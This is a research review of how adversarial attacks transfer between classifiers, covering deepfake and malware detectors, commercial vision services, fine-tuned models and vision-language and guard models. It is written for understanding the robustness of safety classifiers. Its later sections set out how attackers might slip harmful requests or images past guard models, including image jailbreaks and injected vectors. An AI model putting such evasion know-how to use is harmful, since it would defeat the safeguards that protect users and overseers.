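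The low averages also understate how vulnerable the detectors were. For each target, the researchers excluded every substitute that shared its backbone or had trained on all of the target's fake images. They counted an attack on a picture as successful if any remaining substitute, with either algorithm, produced a version that fooled the target. By this measure, 64.5% of attacks succeeded. This is an upper bound, because an attacker without feedback couldn't tell which version had worked. Still, it shows that a low transfer rate from one substitute, or from the average substitute, is poor evidence that a classifier is robust. Some of the vulnerability may come from weak detectors, though. On a mixed test set, they averaged 75% on a measure of how well they ranked fake pictures above real ones, where guessing gives 50%, so many of their correct answers may have been close to the threshold.

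How a network was trained can matter more than its type. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image architectures on adversarial examples, the defence known as adversarial training, and compared them with ordinary versions of the same networks. For the transfer experiments they used four small architectures as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions, and 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They report how many altered pictures the target still classified correctly, so a lower number means more transfer:

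| Substitute | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarial training protected targets well against attacks from ordinary substitutes. Their 48.1% accuracy under these attacks is not far below the 50% to 72% that the 36 adversarially trained networks achieved on unaltered pictures. Against attacks from substitutes that were also adversarially trained, these targets lost that protection and did worse than ordinary ones. Attacks from adversarially trained substitutes were also more effective when the substitute was a convolutional network and the target a transformer, or the reverse. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found a similar pattern in vision-language models that differed only in the part that processes images.

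Awad and colleagues explain this by the features the networks learn. In a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on the texture of the feathers and patches of background. Many networks will learn to use heads and legs, so an attack on those features should transfer better than an attack on a texture that one network relies on. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few pictures, not a measurement across all the networks. The attacks also made much larger changes than the networks had been trained to withstand, and the advantage might be smaller for subtler attacks.

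Similar architectures also helped attacks transfer in this study. Attacks transferred well from a small network to a larger one of the same family, even with ordinary training. MobileNetV3 was vulnerable to attacks from the EfficientNet family, from which its designers had borrowed some elements. A different name is therefore weak evidence that a model's architecture is new to the attacker.

### Commercial vision services

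In laboratory studies, the substitute and the target usually have the same labels and similar training data. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on image services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu without knowing their architectures or training data. They used 180 combinations of substitute and attack algorithm to make 36,000 altered pictures for each of two tasks, recognising objects and guessing a person's gender (which Google's service did not offer). They prepared the pictures using only their own models and sent them to the services only to measure the result.

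An earlier laboratory study found that adversarial examples from one family of networks transferred to all targets, while examples from the other families almost never fooled a network outside their own. Mao and colleagues compared three families and found that none was consistently better for attacking commercial services.

They also calculated how much of the variation in success each factor explained. For object recognition, the target service explained 64.5% of the variation in error rates, and the attack algorithm added another 24 percentage points. The substitute's pretraining and the way the researchers had enriched its training data together added about one point. The substitute's depth added nothing measurable, which fits the small effect of size in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. In a separate test on another family of networks, one intermediate depth did about 8 points better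 than both shallower and deeper versions, so size can matter even when success doesn't steadily rise or fall with it.

To limit the cost, Mao and colleagues used a single family of substitutes for this calculation and compared the three families separately, so the calculation doesn't show that the substitute's architecture hardly matters. The large effect of the target service is also hard to interpret, because the services differ in architecture, training data, labels and other respects. They were also scored differently. The researchers matched each service's labels to their own by hand, and they ignored answers below 50% confidence for two services and below 10% for the other two. The average error rates on altered pictures ran from 6.4% for Alibaba to 23.2% for Google, but the researchers warn against using them to rank the services.

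Pretraining the substitutes lowered the success of ordinary attacks on object recognition and raised it on the gender task, by about two points or less in each case. This does not contradict the deepfake study, which found a large effect when the substitute and target shared the same pretraining. Mao and colleagues' substitutes started from public ImageNet networks, and there is no particular reason to think that the commercial services did.

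### How much is chance

When a transfer rate falls after a change of architecture, the change may not account for all of the fall. In Katzir and Elovici's experiment with handwritten digits, where the targets differed from the substitute only in their random starting values, an adversarial example fooled an average of 8% of the targets. With a larger network and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the average was 36%. These are in effect base transfer rates, and they are low partly because the attack produced examples that only just fooled the substitute. An 8% transfer rate between two different architectures would therefore not prove that the difference protects the target, since a target with the same architecture as the substitute would have been fooled no more often.

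To see how much the substitute's random initialization matters, Katzir and Elovici trained a second substitute on the CIFAR-10 pictures and prepared matching adversarial examples on both. The two substitutes gave the same result in 80% of cases, but most of this agreement came from examples that fooled no target. Without those, agreement fell to 27%. The lower figure somewhat understates agreement, since shared failures count too, but it is the relevant one for an attacker who wants to know which examples will work. An attacker could know the target's architecture, training data and algorithm and still be unable to predict this.

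They also tried the digit examples on 100 random forests, whose design is very different from the substitute's. The examples fooled an average of 74% of the forests, compared with 8% of the networks that shared the substitute's design, probably because the forests were fragile, like the ones in Demontis and colleagues' digit experiment. The examples that worked on forests were mostly not the ones that worked on networks (the correlation was 0.24).

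Researchers usually train each model several times to account for chance variation. Yuan and colleagues trained two copies of each target to get their base rates. The deepfake researchers trained each of their 60 detectors once and acknowledge that they could not measure how much results would vary between training runs. Such variation is unlikely to explain a difference of 22 points averaged over many pairs, but it could more easily explain a difference of three or four points.

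### Classifiers that start from the same public model

Most developers of large classifiers start with a public model already trained on a lot of data, called the base, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own task. An attacker can download the same base and so have part of the target, or something close to it, without access to the target itself.

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning 352 image classifiers from 21 public base models. They used four datasets and tested attacks in about 20,000 pairings of classifiers with the same base. In each pairing, the attacker knew some details of the target's fine-tuning and was wrong about others.

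How much of the base model the developer had retrained mattered most. Transferred attacks were nearly as effective as white-box ones when the developer had left the base unchanged and trained only new layers on top. If the developer had retrained all of the weights, attacks from fine-tuned substitutes were much less effective, and the attacker's other knowledge made almost no difference. The target's fine-tuning dataset was the next most important thing to know, and the number of added layers mattered least.

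The attacker may not need to fine-tune a substitute. Arakelyan and colleagues also prepared attacks using only the public base model, and these generally worked better than attacks from substitutes fine-tuned with partial knowledge of the target. In a test with one base model, they worked about as well as attacks by someone who knew every detail of the target's training but had neither the target's weights nor the base model's. Keeping the fine-tuning data secret would give limited protection against such an attack if the base model is public and the attacker can guess which one it is.

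Three limitations weaken these results somewhat. The researchers compared their attacks with one that queried the target, but they allowed it only ten queries per picture, so beating it is not very impressive. Their success rate counts every altered picture that the target got wrong, including any it would have got wrong unaltered. Both classifiers in every pairing had the same base, so the study doesn't show how much less an attacker would achieve with a different base. The deepfake study partly fills that gap with the 9 to 21 points it found for shared pretraining. Its researchers suggest that fine-tuning does not erase the sensitivities a network picks up in pretraining.

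### What this implies for guard models

Many public guard models are built on a few base models. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested four guard models: two from Meta's Llama family, one built on a Mistral model and one built on Google's Gemma. All of these bases are transformers that process text as pieces of words.

Guard models therefore differ from one another much less than Yuan and colleagues' classifiers did. If the attacker's substitute is another public guard model, it will also be a transformer, so the loss in transfer from a recurrent or convolutional network to a transformer doesn't apply. Llama, Mistral and Gemma use different tokenizers, but all three split words into pieces, so they differ less than a word-level tokenizer and a character-level one. The shortfall of 28.6 points is probably too high for a switch between these families, possibly by a good deal.

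Two guard models with the same base share a network type, pretraining data, and usually a tokenizer. Sharing each of these raised transfer rates in the studies above, so attacks probably transfer better between two guard models built on Llama than between one built on Llama and one built on Gemma. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the measurements of a shared base come from image classifiers, where the attacker can make tiny changes to every pixel. If the image results carry over, the difference will depend on how heavily each developer retrained the base. Two developers who retrained all of the base's weights on different safety data may have ended up with quite different models.

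The developer has no simple rule for choosing a model by size either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the smaller guard model did better than the larger one in two model families, though it measured resistance to attacks in general rather than to transfer attacks.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) directly tested how well attacks transfer from BERT-type classifiers to a guard model, Llama Guard 2, and attributed the variation in transfer rates to the dataset rather than the architecture.

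A guard model built on an unreleased language model is better protected than one fine-tuned from a public model, because outsiders can't download the model it started from. This advantage comes from keeping the weights secret, so it would hold even if the architecture were ordinary. The protection would still be incomplete if the company trained on public collections of harmful requests, because an attacker could train on them too. In the deepfake study, shared training data alone gave attackers an advantage of up to 19 points.

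## What malware detectors show about features, architecture and time

Malware detectors face much the same problem as misuse classifiers. Most sort files into malicious and harmless, they must raise very few false alarms, and motivated attackers try to evade them. The attacker also needs the altered file to still run, just as an altered request must still work on the main model.

Malware research can also separate architecture from the form of the input, because two detectors can share an architecture but use different feature sets, or the reverse. Some detectors take a file's raw bytes as input, and others use one of several feature sets that researchers have devised. Image studies rarely vary the feature set because nearly every image classifier takes pixels as input.

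Malware detectors face real attackers, but those attackers may not use the methods that researchers test. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) points out that there are very few cases of attackers using gradient-based methods to harm a production system. The usual explanation is that easier methods work. The success rates below therefore measure what a skilled attacker could achieve, not what malware authors normally do.

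### Changing a program and changing its description

Nasr and colleagues argue that the usual limit on the size of a change has little meaning for malware, because no person has to look at the file and agree that it is malicious. What matters is whether it does harm when it runs, however many bytes the attacker has changed. They still count changed bytes, but only as a rough measure of how hard the attack was.

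Many detectors classify a feature vector extracted from the program rather than the program itself. For Android apps, this vector is usually a long list of ones and zeros. One entry might record whether the app asks for permission to send text messages, and another whether it contains a particular web address. A researcher can flip any entry in the list, but an attacker has to produce a program whose features match the new list. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe this as the inverse mapping problem in *REPLICANT*. Changing a zero to a one requires adding something to the program, while changing a one to a zero may require removing something the malware needs.

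Experiments that alter only the feature vector tend to overstate what an attacker can do, because they ignore the limits on changing the malware itself. Suppose a detector's score would fall most if the entry for text messages went from one to zero, but the malware makes its money by sending text messages. The attacker has to add some other feature instead, and the code that adds it brings in a third feature, which raises the score again.

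Experiments on real programs can also overstate how often attacks succeed. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier attacks on Android detectors and found that many studies had checked only that the altered app installed and started. This is weak evidence that the malware still works, because malicious code often runs in the background and shows nothing on the screen. The researchers conclude that earlier studies significantly overestimated their success rates.

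Altering malware can break it, which can greatly reduce an attack's real success rate. Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-MALWARE*, ran altered Windows malware in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) and compared its behaviour with the original's. Only 93 of 253 files (37%) altered with an existing toolkit still behaved as before, compared with 217 of 225 (96%) altered with the researchers' more careful method. If 60% of altered files evade a detector but only 37% of the altered files work, the attacker's real success rate is about 22%, assuming broken files evade about as often as working ones. The transfer rate may change less when broken files are excluded, since they can count both among the files that fooled the substitute and among those that fooled the target.

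### Thirty features out of five thousand

Demontis and colleagues ran their Android experiment on feature vectors from Drebin, a collection of around 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious apps. Each vector records the presence or absence of about a million features. They kept the 5,000 features that best separated the two classes, which lowered the detection rate by only 2% on average. They trained the detectors on 30,000 apps and ran the attacks on 1,000 malicious apps from the rest.

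The researchers varied the number of features the attacker could add from 0 to 30. He could not remove any, a rule meant to keep the malware working. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate apps, and then measured the share of malware it missed. Thresholds for misuse classifiers are also commonly set by false-alarm rate.

Most of the results matched those on handwritten digits, but random forests, which most attacks had fooled there, were much more robust.

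The researchers explain this by the kind of change each attack makes. The digit attack shifted almost every pixel slightly, so it very probably altered at least one feature on every path through a tree. The Android attack changed at most 30 of 5,000 features and was unlikely to reach features in all the trees. The same architecture was therefore fragile in one experiment and robust in the other. A developer can't tell how much protection an architecture gives without knowing what kinds of change an attacker can make.

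### Time, architecture and features compared

McFadden and colleagues measured the effects of time, architecture and features separately. They used 224,965 Android apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2024, about 10% of them malicious. Their seven detectors included linear models, a random forest, several neural networks and one detector trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for good decisions). They trained each detector separately on every combination of three feature spaces, or lists of possible features, with 10,000, 11,912 and 379 entries, and two training years, 2021 and 2022. This gave 42 substitutes and 42 targets, or 1,764 pairs, and they repeated everything with ten random seeds.

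The design avoids several common problems. The researchers trained substitutes and targets on separate halves of each year's apps, so even the best-matched pair shared no training data. They tested only malware that every detector caught before any alteration, and took it from the year after the target's training data. They restricted the attack to changes that correspond to real pieces of code, although they calculated each change's effect on the feature vector instead of running every altered app.

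For the query-free measurement, the attack altered each file until it fooled the substitute, and the researchers then gave the finished file to the target:

| What differs, apart from the training apps | Success against the target | Shortfall from a matched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else (matched pair) | 59.4% | – |
| Training year | 59.4% | 0 points |
| Architecture | 44.7% | 14.7 points |
| Feature space | 42.5% | 16.9 points |
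| All of these | 41.3% | 18.1 points |

The average over all 1,764 pairs was 43.3%. In the matched pairs, which serve as a base rate, an attacker who guesses the architecture, features and year correctly still fails about four times in ten. Guessing the wrong architecture reduces his success rate by about a quarter, and guessing the wrong feature space reduces it slightly more. The margins of error are about two and three points, so the difference between these two effects is too small to rank them.

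The separate losses from being wrong about architecture and about features sum to about 32 points, but an attacker who was wrong about both lost only 18, even when the training year also differed. A developer who already uses features that the attacker doesn't know would gain little, on average, from an unusual architecture.

The detector trained by reinforcement learning was a large exception to this average. Only 4.2% of attacks on it succeeded when everything differed. McFadden and colleagues attribute its resistance to its very different training, which makes its decision boundary the least like the others'. Part of the reason may be that it is harder to fool in general. In tests with a matched substitute and some feedback from the target, three older attack methods succeeded against it only 15 to 34% of the time, compared with averages of 62 to 78% across all seven detectors.

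The feature spaces also differ less than the table might suggest. The smallest is a subset of the first, and the largest shares all its features with the first except those for programming interfaces. Many changes that an attacker makes using a longer feature list don't affect a detector with only 379 features. But the small list isn't safer in itself, because attackers who used the same list as the target did well against it in the tests with feedback.

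This study's alterations came from a technique that, according to Scano and colleagues, often produces broken apps, so the real success rates may be lower. The differences between rows should be less affected, because every row relies on the same technique.

### An old substitute and an old target

The training year made no difference to the query-free attack. A substitute trained on 2021 apps worked as well against a target trained on 2022 apps as a substitute trained on 2022 apps did, and the same was true on average with the years swapped. However, the two sets of apps were only a year apart, and the rule for labelling an app as malicious did not change.

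The age of the target did matter. Detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 36% of other malware from that year, 64% of malware from 2022 and 95% of malware from 2024. Attacks also succeeded more often on newer malware, even when the detectors still caught the unmodified version. With up to 20 queries to the target, the success rate rose from 70.0% on malware from the target's training year to 95.4% on malware from three years later. Testing old detectors on new malware therefore raises the measured success rate, and researchers may mistakenly credit the increase to the attack.

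Ordinary updates restored much of the detectors' accuracy but little of their resistance to attack. McFadden and colleagues updated the detectors every month with 400 recent apps, which raised a three-year measure of detection quality from 26.7 to 49.8 out of 100. An attack left unchanged since before the updates still succeeded 88.5% of the time, compared with 93.9% against detectors that weren't updated. When the monthly training also included altered malware, the attack succeeded only 0.8% of the time. The attack could also query the target, so the figures don't show how often a file prepared without feedback would evade detection. They do suggest that learning to detect new malware and learning to resist altered malware are largely separate problems.

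Queries made the attack much more successful throughout the study. With up to 20 queries, each answered only yes or no, it succeeded for 78.8% of the malware across all pairs, compared with 43.3% without queries. On average, it overtook the query-free attack within three queries. Even choosing changes at random succeeded for 59.4% with 20 queries, which suggests that many detectors are weak against the available changes whatever the attacker knows about them.

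### Why the studies disagree

Other studies of malware detectors found anything from almost no transfer to a great deal. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) tested attacks between two copies of MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. One copy was trained on 900,000 files and the other on 12.5 million. In each direction, at most 2 of 400 files altered to fool one copy fooled the other.

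Song and colleagues found the opposite with a less similar pair, MalConv and a model made of decision trees, which reads 2,350 features calculated from each file. More than 80% of the files that evaded one also evaded the other, but fewer than 7% transferred between these models and commercial antivirus products.

Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, also tested MalConv against a tree-based model, in their case a random forest, and found little transfer. They added ssdeep, which has no trained model and compares a file's digital fingerprint with a database of known files. The table shows the share of malware that each detector caught before and after the alterations:

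| Detector the attack was prepared on | MalConv | Random forest | ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 80.1% → 38.2% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 100% → 97.1% |
| Random forest | 84.3% → 84.3% | 60.1% → 46.3% | 100% → 95.8% |
| ssdeep | 80.7% → 81.0% | 84.8% → 74.8% | 100% → 16.5% |

The starting values differ between rows because the attack software could process a different set of files for each detector. ssdeep has perfect scores only because its database contained the original files. In the first row, the random forest lost about 8 detections for every 100 that MalConv lost. The attack on the random forest was weak even against the forest itself, so there was less evasion to transfer.

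Whether detectors read the same features doesn't fully explain why attacks transfer well in some studies and poorly in others. In *REPLICANT*, a different feature space did lower success by 17 points when the architecture stayed the same. But Suciu and colleagues found the least transfer of all, between two models that shared both an architecture and an input format. Song and colleagues found the most, between models that shared neither, while Salman and colleagues found little transfer between nearly the same kinds of detector as Song's.

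The explanation works better if we distinguish the format of the input from the patterns a detector relies on, because two detectors can pick up the same pattern from different formats. Song and colleagues traced each evasion to the changes that caused it. They found that most evasions of both machine-learning models came from one broad kind of change, which altered a file's overall statistics. Those statistics affect both the raw bytes and the calculated features. The antivirus products often failed after very small changes that hardly affected the two models, which suggests that they were matching exact details of known malware. This agrees with the shared-features account.

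The kind of change probably also explains much of the difference between Song's results and Salman's. Salman's attack mostly changed the program's code and kept the file close to its original size, so it may not have exploited the weakness Song found. Salman's study also removed features taken from the file's header and trained its random forest on different data. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

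The training data or the attack could still explain Suciu's result. The researchers tested transfer only with single-step attacks, which calculate all their changes at once and don't correct them afterwards. The examples these attacks produce may only just fool the substitute, like Katzir and Elovici's digit examples, which seldom transferred even between networks of the same design. So although the near-zero result is good evidence that a shared architecture and input format don't guarantee transfer, it is weak evidence that attacks on malware detectors can't transfer.

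An attacker doesn't have to guess how a published model works. Google had released the model that Gmail uses to send attachments to the right malware scanner, so Nasr and colleagues could prepare attacks on an exact copy. They fooled the model in 90% of cases. They then helped Google deploy a defended version with some details kept secret, and the success rate fell to 20%, even when the attacks changed almost four times as many bytes.

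### Two ways to overstate transfer

*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks prepared on a small neural network succeeded against a random forest 52.9% of the time. For two reasons, this figure overstates what a query-free attacker could do, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that attacks carry over between very different architectures.

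The researchers trained the substitute on the random forest's outputs, which an attacker who makes no queries wouldn't have. Even so, the substitute was not a very good copy, and classified only 74% of unaltered test files correctly.

As in Arakelyan and colleagues' study, the success rate includes the target's ordinary errors. The random forest classified 88.2% of unaltered files correctly, so by this definition an attacker who changed nothing would have succeeded 11.8% of the time, though the paper's table gives 0% for this case. The attack lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 47.1%. If the files that the forest misclassified at the start stayed misclassified, the attack changed the result for about 47% of the files it had classified correctly.

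About half of the test files were harmless, so some of the "successes" were harmless files that the forest now classified as malicious, which doesn't help a malware author. Counting these files hardly affects the total here, because the share of malware that the forest detected fell by a similar amount, from 89.3% to 47.5%, but it could matter a good deal with a less balanced classifier.

The researchers call their result an upper bound because the attack altered only feature vectors. The attack could shift each of the 30 features slightly, which makes it more like the digit attack that defeated random forests in Demontis and colleagues' experiment than the Android attack that random forests resisted. The study also complicates the explanation of Suciu's result, because its single-step attack did better than its multi-step one (52.9% against 45.2% at their best). Single-step attacks can evidently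 transfer, at least where the attacker may change every feature by a small amount.

### What carries over to language

Both measurement problems also apply to guard models. Researchers could keep ordinary errors out of the success rate by testing only items that every classifier catches in unaltered form, as McFadden and colleagues did. But this would leave out the less obvious cases, where a classifier may be easiest to fool.

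As with malware, an altered request to a language model must still work, but this is harder to check. A researcher can run a program before and after the change and compare what it does. A request to a language model works if the answer is useful to the attacker. Usefulness is a matter of degree, depends on the model and can vary between attempts. A study that records only whether the guard model let the request through therefore doesn't show whether the request still worked.

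Rewording a request can also change its correct label, because it can change what the request asks for. A guard model that lets the new version through may therefore be right to do so, whereas a malicious program whose bytes have changed is still malicious as long as it does the same thing. Malware labels are not perfectly objective, since researchers usually take them from the votes of antivirus scanners. When McFadden and colleagues required four scanners to agree instead of two, their detectors missed 47% of the following year's malware instead of 64%. But researchers can check what a program does, while the label of a request depends on a developer's policy.

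Attackers also face different constraints in the two fields. A program can contain code that never runs, so a malware author can add features without affecting what the program does. A language model processes its whole prompt, so anything an attacker adds may change the answer. But an attacker can reword a request more freely than a malware author can rewrite a program, which has to follow strict rules. It isn't clear which attacker has the easier task, and success rates from malware research aren't reliable estimates for guard models.

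The effect of the feature space probably carries over only partly to guard models. In *REPLICANT*, a short feature list completely hid many of the attacker's changes from the target. Guard models with different tokenizers still receive the same words, so changing the tokenizer should hide much less. A guard model that receives only part of a conversation is a closer parallel, because changes to the rest can't affect its output.

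The 15-point effect of architecture is probably at the high end of what to expect for guard models, if it applies to them at all, because it comes from comparisons among linear models, decision trees and neural networks, while the public guard models that developers commonly use are all transformers. The detector trained by reinforcement learning may also have been protected more by its unusual training than by its type of network. Two guard models with nearly identical architectures could still differ in how they were trained.

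## Text, images and internal representations

An attack can transfer only if the target model's input processing preserves the alteration. It mostly does for text, because a guard model receives the same words as the substitute model, apart from differences in the tokenizer and the template. Transfer is harder with images, because two guard models can receive identical pixels and still pass very different numbers to the part that makes the decision.

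### Words and pixels

A language model looks up the vector for each token in a fixed table, so an attacker who can only send text can swap one token for another but can't send something halfway between the two. Each of a pixel's three colours has 256 levels, so an attacker who can send images can change them in small steps and follow the gradient quite closely. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) describe images as far more open to manipulation than text for this reason.

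Images also give an attacker more options than text does. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) note that a short string of tokens can take something like 10^100 forms, while a 512 by 512 pixel image can take about 10^1,900,000. They suggest that with so much freedom, an attack may produce an image that fits the quirks of only one model. This can't fully explain why attacks fail to transfer, though, because attacks often do transfer between ordinary image classifiers, which offer similar freedom.

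### From a picture to vectors

The public vision-language models in these studies mostly have three parts:

- The *vision encoder* computes vectors that describe the patches of a picture. It is often a public model such as CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text.
- The *connector*, a small network also called a projector or adapter, converts those vectors into the kind that the language model uses for tokens.
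- The *language model* processes the converted vectors together with the user's text.

The language model therefore receives vectors rather than pixels, and the same picture can reach two models as quite different vectors. An alteration tuned to one encoder and connector may have no particular effect with another pair. Text becomes vectors too, but each model has learned its own vectors for the same words, so a change of wording is the same change in every model.

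### The same function computed in two ways

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple mathematical model to separate changes to an input from changes to a representation. For example, two networks might each compute a representation and output a weighted sum of its entries. The first has the representation (*a*, *b*) and weights (1, 0). The second reverses the order, with the representation (*b*, *a*) and weights (0, 1), so both networks output *a*.

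If an attacker alters the input so that *a* rises by 1, both outputs rise by 1. If the attacker instead adds 1 directly to the first entry of each network's internal representation, the first network's output still rises by 1, but the second network's output doesn't change, because its first entry is *b*, which has a weight of zero.

The general version works the same way. The first network computes *f(x) = w · φ(x)*, where *φ(x)* is a representation with *H* entries and *w* holds the weights. The second uses the representation *Q⁻¹φ(x)* and the weights *Qᵀw*, where *Q* is any invertible matrix. *Q* and *Q⁻¹* cancel in the product, so both networks compute the same function.

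1. *A change to the input* has exactly the same effect on both networks, whatever *Q* is.

2. *A change δ to the representation* moves the first output by *w · δ* and the second by *w · (Qδ)*. These are equal only if *Q* happens to leave the product unchanged, which requires the two representations to line up in the direction that matters for the output.

To see how likely that is, suppose that *Q* is a random rotation or reflection and that the attacker picks the best *δ* against the first network. The transfer ratio *R* is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, and it equals the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*. Its average is zero, because the change pushes the second network's output the wrong way half the time. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

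*E|R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))*.

Language models with seven or eight billion parameters often have representations with 4,096 entries. For *H* = 4,096, the formula gives √(2 / 12,868), or about 0.012, so the attack typically moves the second network's output by about 1% as much as the first's. By Gupta and colleagues' bound, the chance of even a 10% effect is below three in a billion. Their proof shows that the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially with *H*, although they write that the size of the harm does. The average effect is proportional to 1/√*H*, so a representation four times as long halves it.

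*R* is the gradient alignment from the linear account, measured on the representation instead of the pixels. However, the model makes the very restrictive assumption that the two networks compute the same function, so changes to the input transfer perfectly. Real classifiers may respond differently to altered inputs and, as the researchers acknowledge, real networks differ by more than a rotation.

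A further problem with applying the theorem to pictures is that, under its definitions, altering a picture changes the input. If two vision-language models computed the same function of the pixels, the same altered picture would fool both, however different their connectors were. Gupta and colleagues treat a picture as a change to the representation because that is roughly what it is for the language model. I think this analogy is helpful, but it isn't enough for the theorem to prove that image attacks must fail to transfer.

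### Tests on classifiers and language models

The researchers first tested the idea on ten CIFAR-10 image classifiers that had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting values. Attacks on the pixels worked about as well on new classifiers as on the ones used to prepare them, or slightly less well. Attacks on the internal layers were just as successful against the classifiers they were prepared on but transferred much less. Larger changes to the internal layers made these attacks stronger on the original classifiers but did not improve transfer. Attacks on an early layer occasionally transferred, possibly because the networks' representations had not diverged much by that layer.

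Different starting values were enough to misalign the representations, even with the same architecture and training data.

The language-model test used eight models in three groups, with representations of the same length within each group. The attack gave the model vectors directly instead of words, to try to make it comply with harmful requests. Vectors prepared on one model mostly had no effect on the others in its group. The attack was erratic even on the models it was prepared on, which the researchers list as a limitation. But they found strong transfer when they repeated the test on one Llama model and 12 copies of it, fine-tuned on three datasets for different lengths of time.

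They used two measures of how similar the models were. Cosine similarity compares two models' vectors for the same text entry by entry. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between texts, and is high if the same texts are close together and the same texts are far apart in both models.

| Pair of models | Cosine similarity | CKA | Transfer of vector attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one Llama model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | consistent |
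| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 | almost none |

The attacks failed to transfer between some unrelated models even though their CKA was close to the maximum of 1. This can happen because rotating a representation doesn't change the distances between texts and so doesn't change CKA. Two models can therefore have a CKA of 1 and be as badly misaligned as the pair in the theorem.

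Some researchers argue that the representations of large models are converging, and Gupta and colleagues warn that attacks on representations might then transfer widely. But these attacks would still fail if the representations converged by CKA's measure without matching entry by entry.

A user of a deployed guard model can't insert vectors into it, so the experiments are mainly useful for showing what might happen to an altered image after the encoder and connector process it.

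### Altered pictures in vision-language models

Schaeffer and colleagues ran the largest test of whether image attacks transfer between models, using altered pictures meant to make more than 40 public vision-language models answer harmful requests. A picture always worked on the models it was prepared on. It had little or no effect on others, even when they shared a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked one, and preparing it on eight models at once didn't help. The exceptions were models that started out identical to the attacked one and differed only slightly in later training.

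The researchers suspect that the connector, which feeds the picture into the language model, affects whether an attack transfers. In one comparison, two models started from identical parts. One had its connector and language model trained together throughout, while the other had its connector trained alone first. The attack did not transfer from the first model to the second. Training the connector alone first is much like giving it a different starting point, so the result suggests that how a picture enters the language model is critical to transfer.

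Gupta and colleagues later found some support for this. No two of the vision-language models they compared produced similar vectors just after the connector. When they skipped the encoder and connector and prepared the attack directly on the vectors that the language model receives, it did transfer. They also attacked 16 of these models with text alone, preparing each attack on two models and testing it on the other 14. Success rates on the new models ranged from 0 to 100%. They tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. Sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference, as expected for attacks without images.

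The two studies aren't fully independent, because Schaeffer worked on both and both relied mainly on the same collection of models. Both also covered models with separate connectors, while Gupta and colleagues say that most of the largest commercial models learn to process images and text together from the start. They cite an earlier study that also found poor transfer between some models of that kind, but two negative results on a few models are too little evidence to settle the question.

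Image attacks have transferred in other studies. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that they had failed to find transferable attacks, but did not claim that none exist. Gupta and colleagues list several successful attacks and three ways they differ from the failed ones. Some changed what the picture visibly shows. Some only made the model's output more toxic in general, rather than getting it to follow harmful instructions. Others aimed at one particular output, whereas a single picture in the failed attacks had to work for many different requests. Nobody has established which difference matters most.

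Newer work emphasizes the vision encoder more. Malik and colleagues found that altered pictures work mainly through the encoder, and that the vectors it passes to the language model already carry the attack. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) found that attacks aimed at a particular output transferred notably better between models with similar encoders. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) suggests this may be because different encoders give weight to different regions of the same picture.

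The attacks had different goals, which may explain why some transferred better between similar encoders while others were not helped by a shared encoder. To make a model misdescribe a picture, it may be enough to corrupt the encoder's representation of it, which would affect any language model that uses the same encoder. Getting a model to follow many different harmful instructions may take a more specific set of vectors, which a different connector could easily scramble. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

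If it is right, the failed attacks are less reassuring about image guards than they seem. An image guard has to recognise what a picture shows. An attacker may only need to disrupt that recognition to get a harmful picture past the guard, and such an attack might transfer more easily than one that has to make a model follow instructions.

### Four image guards

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between actual guard models, all of which judge a picture together with a text request. They altered photographs of everyday scenes so that a guard model would flag them as unsafe. The attacker in this scenario wants to disrupt a service by spreading harmless-looking pictures that get users' requests blocked.

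The researchers prepared the pictures on one guard model at a time, with full knowledge of that model, then tested them on all four. They paired the pictures with realistic, harmless requests that the attacker had not seen.

| Guard model that judged the picture | Altered pictures flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| The one used to prepare the attack | 75.6–85.9% |
| Any of the other three | 0.7–3.7% |

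Ordinary mistakes account for almost none of the transfer figure, since the guards flagged at most 0.4% of unaltered pictures. The second row counts all altered pictures, not only those that fooled the substitute, so the transfer rate as defined earlier could be somewhat higher, but it would not exceed about 5%.

These very low numbers are weak evidence about attempts to get harmful material through, because the attack caused false alarms and the opposite error may behave differently. To cause a false alarm, the attacker has to push a harmless picture towards features that a guard model associates with harm. A harmful picture only has to be pushed away from those features to get through, and it may not matter where it ends up. The four guards passed nearly all ordinary pictures, so a picture with features that one of them doesn't recognise might well pass too. If so, an alteration too imprecise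 to cause false alarms on a second guard model could still cause it to miss misuse.

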